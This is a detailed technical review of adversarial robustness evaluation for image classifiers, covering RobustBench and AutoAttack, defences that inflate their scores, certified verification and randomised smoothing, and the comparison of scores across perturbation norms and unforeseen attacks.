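The 2024 network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues), was still at the top of RobustBench in April 2026. All these networks use adversarial training, and most of the gain came from larger networks and more training images.

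### Scaling and the human ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, from generators of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. Larger networks and datasets shrink the first two terms but not E. Better synthetic images lower E and change B, so the formula can estimate what would happen with perfect images.

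The fit suggested that the previous record network was too large for the amount of computing its designers had used. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. This raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then used more computing to reach the record of 73.71%.

The formula also predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. This estimate is good evidence that scaling alone is impractical, but it is weak evidence for an exact limit because it extrapolates almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the record network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations.

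To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the record network had got wrong. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. If both they and GPT-4 would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, the people's overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

This estimate of the human ceiling is probably too high. People also make some mistakes on easy images, and the attacks targeted the network, so changes designed to fool people could cause more errors. Three researchers from one team are also a very small sample.

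The images are a bigger problem for the leaderboard. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 to be invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers identified the original class and nobody did so confidently. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for instance because an attacked horse now looked like another animal. The organisers of RobustBench had assumed that a change of 8/255 would not alter the true label, but it apparently does for at least 7% of the test images when the attack targets a very robust network. A classifier that gave the original label for these images would be scored as correct even though it disagreed with people.

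Removing the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49%. This somewhat overstates the correction, because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so removing them could only raise the score. A fair comparison between networks would also have to check the images they classified correctly.

### Defences that the suite tests badly

RobustBench has good reason to exclude networks that run an optimisation loop. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that adjust the image or the network during classification, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The table compares five of them with the ordinary network each was built on, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

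| Defence | Computing time | Reported | Re-tested | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Image repair by contrastive learning | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Purification with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defences made an already robust network slightly worse. The last defence in the table did make an undefended network more robust, but the result was still far less robust than an adversarially trained network and took 176 times as long to run.

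Some of the inflated scores came from running AutoAttack on the underlying network and then testing the full defence on the resulting images. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original by default. The underlying networks were robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. The neural ODE defence had 60.9% accuracy on images from AutoAttack, but 52.2% on images from Auto-PGD when failed attempts were kept instead of being replaced with the originals.

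The anti-adversary defence exposes a weakness in attacks that rely on the loss. It changes each image to make the network more confident in its existing prediction, which almost never changes that prediction. The resulting near-certainty flattens the loss, making both PGD and Square Attack less effective. RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to the same level with and without the defence.

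A network can also meet the entry rules and still get too high a score. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a trained network by replacing internal values close to their average with the average itself. Small changes to those values then have no effect, so their gradients are zero. The table gives RobustBench's results for three networks with this operation and one with a neural ODE layer. The tailored attack on the MeanSparse networks was Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient, and the one on the neural ODE network used images that Auto-PGD had generated on the original network.

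| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the second 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE on the 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition raised its network's score under AutoAttack, but the tailored attack brought each network below its original score. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the original networks did not face the same attacks, and two of the declines from the original score are well under a point, but none of the apparent gains remained. The leaderboard marks the neural ODE result as potentially unreliable but not the three MeanSparse results, so the warning also misses some failures.

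Two 2026 papers report scores above 73.71% for networks not on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the final layer of existing networks with one that measures an image's distance from a typical example of each class. In Wang's tests, this raised the 2024 record network's accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. Wang recognised that the new layer masks gradients and attacked it through two smoother substitutes and with Square Attack. This is a serious attempt at an adaptive attack, but Wang designed both the attack and the defence.

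Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% robust accuracy for a network of simulated oscillators trained without adversarial examples. The oscillators start from random states, which breaks the leaderboard's second rule, so they used AutoAttack's version for randomised defences and say the result is not directly comparable with the leaderboard. The diffusion purifier DiffPure scored 71.29% on the same test, but its robustness later fell sharply under corrected attacks, so 76.63% is best treated as a provisional upper bound.

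### Shorter versions of the suite

AutoAttack can require thousands of network evaluations per image, which tempts researchers to leave parts out. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured what each part contributes by running the suite on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against three ordinary robust networks and one that masks its gradients. The table shows the attack success rates converted to accuracies.

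| Attacks run | Large convolutional | Small convolutional | Transformer | Masked gradients | Queries per image (first network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 34.4% | 196 |
| + Auto-PGD, DLR | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 23.3% | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.0% | 23.3% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.0% | 13.7% | 6,683 |

On the ordinary networks, the first two attacks accounted for essentially all of the drop in accuracy and used about a fifth of the queries. Melis, Scionis and colleagues conclude that the rest of the suite is not worth the extra queries for such networks. But it is hard to know in advance whether a network is ordinary. Square Attack, the part of the suite most likely to reveal masked gradients, lowered accuracy by almost ten points on the network that had them. This evidence gives less reason to keep FAB,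 although it was the strongest single attack on some of the networks from 2019.

Making the suite larger seems to help even less. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested an extended version of AutoAttack on one network. The extended version raised the attack success rate by only 0.08 percentage points and took more than five times as much computation.

Wang used a reduced suite without FAB, with 40 steps per run and a quarter of the test images, and got scores about half a point above those on RobustBench. For example, the 2024 record network scored 74.1% instead of 73.71%. The weaker attacks may explain the difference, but so may the choice of images, since the standard error is about 0.9 points with 2,500 images and an accuracy near 74%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran all four attacks but used only 1,024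 images, so the standard error can reach 1.6 points.

Errors of this size matter a great deal when somebody compares a score from a reduced suite with one from the leaderboard. The two record networks of 2023 are only 0.38 points apart, so overstating the lower score by half a point would reverse their order. The errors hardly matter when a defence fails completely, or when a researcher compares two networks on the same images with the same attacks.

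## Certified accuracy, a lower bound that no attack can give

Unlike AutoAttack, a proof covers every allowed change to an image, including any that a future attack might find. But attempts to find a proof often fail or take too long, which leaves some images with neither a successful attack nor a proof.

The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is the share of images for which a network's robustness at that budget is undecided. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives figures for six networks, each tested on 10,000 images. The verifier α,β-CROWN, a program that looks for either a proof or an adversarial example, had 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones to get the highest possible robust accuracy. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

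| Dataset and budget (ℓ∞) | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
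| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8% to 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but the range of possible values for its robust accuracy contains the standard network's whole range. Either network could therefore be more robust. A ranking by certified accuracy would favour the standard network partly because its robustness is easier to prove.

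### Bound propagation

Verifiers are formal methods, which derive guarantees by mathematical reasoning instead of trials. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers their use on neural networks. The simplest verifier is interval bound propagation, which replaces each input value with the range that the budget allows, then computes the range of every later value, layer by layer.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two hidden units. The classifier is right while its margin is positive:

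h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

margin = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.05

The margin on the original input is 0.55. The lowest margin combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, because h₂ has a negative weight.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Margin | 0.25 to 0.85 | −0.05 to 1.15 |

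At a budget of 0.05 the margin stays above zero, which proves that no allowed change fools the network. At 0.1 the proof fails, although no adversarial example exists there either. The figure of −0.05 combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and x₁ can't have both values at once. The true minimum margin is 0.15, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3.

Linear bound propagation avoids this error by expressing each value as a formula in the inputs. Here x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so the margin is −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.05, and its minimum is exactly 0.15. If a hidden unit can fall on either side of zero, no single line describes it, so the verifier encloses it between two lines and loses some precision.

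Branch and bound recovers precision by splitting the problem. If we cut the range of x₁ at 0.6, plain intervals give a lowest margin of 0.15 on one part and 0.05 on the other. Both are positive, which completes the proof. α,β-CROWN combines splitting with linear bounds. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so branch and bound often runs out of time.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

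Interval bounds are usually too wide to be useful on a network trained only against PGD. For example, Melis and colleagues' verifier could not certify the CIFAR-10 network or four others, including an MNIST network with 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.1.

Certified training therefore adds the interval bounds to the training loss. A typical version is:

loss = (1 − w) · loss on PGD images + w · upper bound on the loss from intervals

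The PGD term underestimates the worst loss within the budget, and the interval term overestimates it. Melis and colleagues replaced the true labels in the PGD term with the class probabilities that an adversarially trained network gives for the clean image. As they lowered w on TinyImageNet, clean and AutoAttack accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. The table shows their final networks.

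| Dataset and budget (ℓ∞) | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

These gaps are small, but only because training made the networks easy to verify. The highest certified accuracy in their comparison for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, an earlier network whose design limits how fast its scores can change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks of this kind as the clear leaders at that budget. The record network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under attack, 33 points above SortNet's certified accuracy, though some of that difference may not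 be real robustness.

Small differences between training methods deserve little weight. *CTBENCH* (2024) found that the advantages claimed for recent methods shrank significantly once the older methods were tuned as carefully. Melis and colleagues compared their method with those better-tuned results and beat the other networks of the usual design by an average of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. But the standard network from the competition, trained with one of the older methods, has 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, almost a point more than theirs.

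### What the 2026 competition adds

α,β-CROWN won the competition's main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which its makers produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. These shares are not accuracies, because the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones. One set had 60 images from the six networks above, chosen to include 18 on which α,β-CROWN had already run out of time. It solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33.

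SuperSimple may be the most informative entry. It is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 violations to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. So an ordinary attack finds most of the failures a leading verifier can, and the verifier's main contribution is to settle the images on which the attack fails.

One set of artificial problems was an exception. Its designers had hidden violations where PGD would struggle to find them. SuperSimple found none of these, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

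### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation has to follow every layer, which is hard for a large network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the network's interior. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common answer. The voting procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where:

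R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The proof asks which network would lose votes fastest as the image moves. With two classes, the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the change δ. Its vote for the original class falls to:

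Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.2 lowers the vote from 90% to about 68%, and one of length 0.32 lowers it to 50%, which is no longer a majority. If we know only p_A and p_B, we can't certify a larger radius, because the network might be this worst case. Real networks usually aren't, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) notes that their true robustness is often at least twice the certified radius.

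Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit for p_A, and set p_B to one minus that limit. If the limit was not above one half, the procedure abstained. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, which needed four times as much noise, they certified 12%, with 44% clean accuracy.

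Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the confidence limit for p_A is about 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of 3.8σ, or about 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

This ceiling can be used to check published figures. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, which is below the ceiling. It also reports 8.52% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. Plain smoothing would need about 10¹⁶ copies of each image to certify that radius, so the second figure must depend on a further argument about the network.

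### One norm and one budget

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. If an attacker alters all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount t, the ℓ2 length of the change is t√3072, or about 55t. An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to about 1.5/255, below the usual 8/255. Even 0.95, the largest radius that smoothing with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies can certify, covers only 4.4/255, so these settings can't certify the usual ℓ∞ budget this way for any image.

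Defenders reply that other kinds of noise protect against other changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier results with uniform noise, including 69.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the absolute changes to all values sum to at most 0.5. Smoothing also gives each image its own certified radius, so one run yields certified accuracy at every budget up to the largest one it can certify.

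Bound propagation can cover any set of changes that a user can describe to the verifier. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases in a set of competition problems about camera movements, but the movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

### Sampling errors and software errors

A smoothing certificate does not cover the original network used without noise. A deployed system must also hold a vote for every image, usually with fewer noisy copies than certification uses. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can force many more abstentions by making the vote nearly even.

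The chance of a wrong certificate is easier to deal with. At 0.1% per image, we should expect at most ten wrong certificates in a test set of 10,000 images. Lowering the chance to one in a million reduces the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.25 only from 0.95 to 0.91.

Lipschitz networks can be certified without sampling, because their design guarantees that a score changes by at most K times the ℓ2 length of the change to the input. When the sign of one score decides between two classes, the certified radius is the score's absolute value divided by K. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million.

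Proofs without sampling still depend on correct software. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the verifier NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results, so an answer very close to the boundary can differ between machines. As a long-term remedy, the organisers would require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program could check.

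### Clean accuracy and unseen inputs

Certifiable networks also lose clean accuracy, almost 20 points for Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Defenders of smoothing attribute part of this loss to using the same noise for every image, since small radii need little noise and large radii need a lot. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to set the noise level for each image and certifies that the level stays the same nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, this method improved certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 by a relative 20% over earlier methods that adapt the noise, and took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

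Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, raise a more basic objection, that certifying a finite set of test images cannot show that a classifier is robust in general. No classifier that gives at least two different answers can be robust at every point of a continuous input space, because its answer must change somewhere, and for any budget some inputs are close enough to that boundary to fail. In their example, a classifier with one input feature classifies all five training points correctly but switches class at about 0.695, so the training point 0.7 is not robust to a change of 0.1.

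Certified accuracy, like clean accuracy, only estimates how often a classifier succeeds on inputs like those in the test set. A system can also compute a certificate for each new input and withhold its prediction if it can't produce one. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction would stay the same under every allowed change to the input, so the prediction may still be wrong.

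## How scores compare across threat models

A certified accuracy or an accuracy under attack applies to only one threat model. Two scores are directly comparable only if they share the norm, the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the attack, and scores from different papers often don't. For example, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reported 71.0% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on ℓ∞ changes with a budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) reported 50.7% for another such network, but with a budget of 0.03, almost twice as large. The papers also used different network designs and attacks, so we can't tell from these figures which training worked better.

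Scores from different tests can rank two networks only in special cases. Suppose network A has a certified accuracy of 60% at 8/255, and network B has 50% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 in the same norm. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so at 4/255 A's robust accuracy is at least 60%. B's is at most 50%, so A is more robust at that budget. If A had been tested at 4/255 and B at 8/255, the same scores would not show which network is more robust at either budget.

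Differences in the attacker's knowledge can matter just as much, as the black-box and white-box results of Mądry and colleagues showed. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) also considers the defender's knowledge. A defender may have trained against all, some or none of the attacks in the test. If the defender trained against all of them, the score is likely to overstate the network's robustness when real attackers do something new.

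### How little two budgets overlap

The two usual CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, each allow changes that the other rules out. The ℓ∞ budget forms a 3,072-dimensional cube around the original image. The cube's corners are at an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74 from the image, about 3.5 times the ℓ2 budget. A random point inside the cube is at an ℓ2 distance very close to 1.0, so the ℓ2 budget covers almost none of the cube's volume.

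An attacker who changes values by 8/255 each uses up an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 after changing 254 of the 3,072 values. A guarantee under one threat model therefore implies only a weak guarantee under the other. A network that resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 0.03. Resistance to every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 guarantees resistance to ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255.

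Some researchers also use the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Maini and colleagues set an ℓ1 budget of 12, which is enough to turn four black pixels white. A change of 0.03 to every value, which their ℓ∞ budget allows, would have an ℓ1 norm of 92.

### Average and union accuracy

A researcher who tests a network in several norms can average the scores or report the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack. This share is called the union accuracy because the attacker may choose any perturbation from the union of the allowed sets. PGD with restarts follows the same counting rule across restarts.

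Average accuracy and union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack, can rank networks differently. Suppose two networks are tested on ten images. Network A classifies images 1 to 6 correctly under the ℓ∞ attack and images 5 to 9 under the ℓ2 attack. Its scores are 60% and 50%, an average of 55%, but its union accuracy is only 20% because only images 5 and 6 are correct under both attacks. Network B classifies images 1 to 4 correctly under both attacks and the rest under neither, so its average and union accuracy are both 40%, which is below A's average but above A's union accuracy.

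Readers can't calculate the union accuracy from a paper that reports only a separate accuracy for each norm. If those accuracies are 60% and 50%, the union accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how much the two sets of correctly classified images overlap.

Tramèr and Boneh consider the union the more natural measure for security, since an attacker can pick whichever change works on each image. The average makes sense if the types of change occur in fixed proportions regardless of the image, which is more typical of accidents than of attacks.

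### Training against one norm at the expense of another

Tramèr and Boneh used an artificial task to show why robustness in one norm can conflict with robustness in another. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong input usually equals the class, and many noisy, weak inputs are each slightly correlated with it. For example, there might be 10,000 weak inputs, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

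A classifier that uses only the strong input resists ℓ∞ changes of 0.06, which are too small to turn +1 into −1, but an ℓ1 change of size 2 applied entirely to that input can. A second classifier adds up the weak inputs. Their sum averages 300 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100, so this classifier is nearly always right. An ℓ1 change of size 2 moves the sum by only 2, but an ℓ∞ change of 0.06 to every weak input moves it by 600 and reverses the answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can average better than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

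The proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for real images, which are far more complicated, but the experiments found it in networks trained with existing methods. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2000/255, or about 7.8, in the ℓ1 norm. They trained some networks on one kind of attack and others on both, and tested each on 1,000 images.

| Training | Average | Union |
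|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| Both attacks on every image | 62.5% | 59.4% |
| The more damaging attack on each image | 64.1% | 61.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained network was more accurate than the ℓ1-trained one under ℓ∞ changes (71.0% versus 53.4%), but its union accuracy was less than a third as high. Training on both attacks raised union accuracy considerably. If robustness to one norm did not conflict with robustness to the other, a single network could have matched each specialist in its own norm and reached a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best network fell about five points short of that.

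Maini and colleagues added the ℓ2 norm, with a budget of 0.5, and proposed a way to train on all three norms at once. Their attack is called multi steepest descent. At each step, it computes one candidate move per norm, returns each candidate to that norm's allowed set, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results and adds the average across the three norms.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
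|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Worst of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 55.1% | 47.0% |

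The first network has much higher ℓ∞ accuracy than the second but lower union accuracy. The last two networks have nearly the same average accuracy, but their union accuracies differ by more than six points. The network trained on the worst of the three attacks has a union accuracy 4.5 points below its lowest accuracy on any single attack, so attacks in different norms fool it on partly different images.

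The ℓ1-trained networks in the two papers differed greatly in robustness. Tramèr and Boneh's had higher union accuracy than the other network they trained on a single type of perturbation, while Maini and colleagues' had almost no robustness to any type. Although Maini and colleagues' network withstood ℓ1 PGD reasonably well, it failed against attacks that use no gradients, a familiar sign of gradient masking. Knowing that a network was trained on ℓ1 changes is therefore a poor guide to what it can resist.

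Gradient masking can also appear only when the tester changes norms. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network had learned thresholds that filter out pixel values up to the training budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ∞ attacker can't raise them past the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, by concentrating the budget on a few pixels, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Gradient-free attacks broke the network in both ℓ1 and ℓ2. Anyone testing an ℓ∞-trained network in a second norm should therefore run at least one gradient-free attack.

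Even union accuracy covers only attacks that make one kind of change to each image. Tramèr and Boneh also tried mixtures, such as using part of the budget for a small rotation or shift and the rest for ℓ∞ noise. This mixture reduced the accuracy of networks trained on both kinds of change from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy by only about three points.

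Talluri reported in 2026 that leading CIFAR-10 networks still had a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst case. The exact figure deserves little weight because it depends on which attacks are in the set, and adding an attack can lower the worst case but never raise it.

### Attacks that the defender did not expect

In all these experiments, at least some of the networks had trained on the attacks in the test. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to test networks on attacks that are new to them. It consists of six attacks that the defender is not supposed to train on. One uses the ℓ1 norm. The others warp the image, alter it in the compressed JPEG format, or add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. In each case the attacker searches for the most damaging version, and the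 snowflakes produced this way were more damaging than randomly generated ones even though they were fainter.

An attack's budget has no natural exchange rate with another's, since nobody can say how much fog equals 4/255. Kang and colleagues therefore scored a network on each attack relative to networks trained against it:

score = 100 × (network's accuracy, summed over six budgets) / (best accuracy from training on that attack, summed over the same budgets)

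The final score is the mean over the six attacks. The table shows the results of raising the budget in ℓ∞ training on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
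| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The ℓ∞ score and the score against unforeseen attacks both rose up to a training budget of 4. Between 4 and 16, the ℓ∞ score rose another 17 points, while the score against unforeseen attacks fell by almost five. The network trained at 32 was hardly better against unforeseen attacks than the one trained at 1, and its clean accuracy was 15 points lower. A researcher who chose among these networks by ℓ∞ score would have picked one that was less robust to unforeseen attacks than the network trained at 4.

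In a 2023 revision of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark. It now uses all of ImageNet and eight core attacks. Most of the attacks are new, including one that overlays wood grain and one that covers the image with coloured polygons (kaleidoscope). Each attack uses PGD to adjust the settings of the effect instead of the pixels. The score is now a plain average of the eight accuracies, so it isn't comparable with the older ratio. The last column of the table gives the lowest of the eight, which is an upper limit on union accuracy.

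| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Average of eight | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large transformer | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞-trained | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞-trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
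| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

DINOv2 leads on the unforeseen attacks although it had no adversarial training and does badly on ℓ∞ perturbations. Elsewhere the paper lists its ℓ∞ accuracy as 27.7%, which is probably a copying error. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no ℓ∞ robustness but still scores almost twice as high as the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Much of that difference must come from its newer design and larger training set, because adversarial training clearly helps among the three ResNet-50s.

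Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averaged 3.9 points higher than the ℓ∞-trained one across eight attacks. Their results for individual attacks support this less than the average does, because the gap comes from the JPEG attack, under which the ℓ2-trained network had 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one had 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the averages are 10.2% for ℓ2 training and 10.4% for ℓ∞ training.

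Dai and colleagues tested more budgets in MultiRobustBench, which runs nine types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 CIFAR-10 networks. Like Kang and colleagues, they divide each network's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a reference network trained on that attack. One leaderboard ranks networks by their average ratio and another by their lowest.

The highest average score was 67.76, and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. The networks ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average took the top three places by worst-case score, and they had the three lowest clean accuracies of the 16 networks. The top network by average had 88.87% clean accuracy, compared with 72.47% for the top network by worst-case score.

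A ratio of 3.30 means that some attack left the best network with at most 3.3% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing. A classifier that gave every image the same label would lead the worst-case table by a wide margin, so the difference between a score of 2 and a score of 3 is weak evidence that one network is more robust. The worst-case score also uses the lowest accuracy under any single one of the 180 attacks. The union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, could be lower but not higher.

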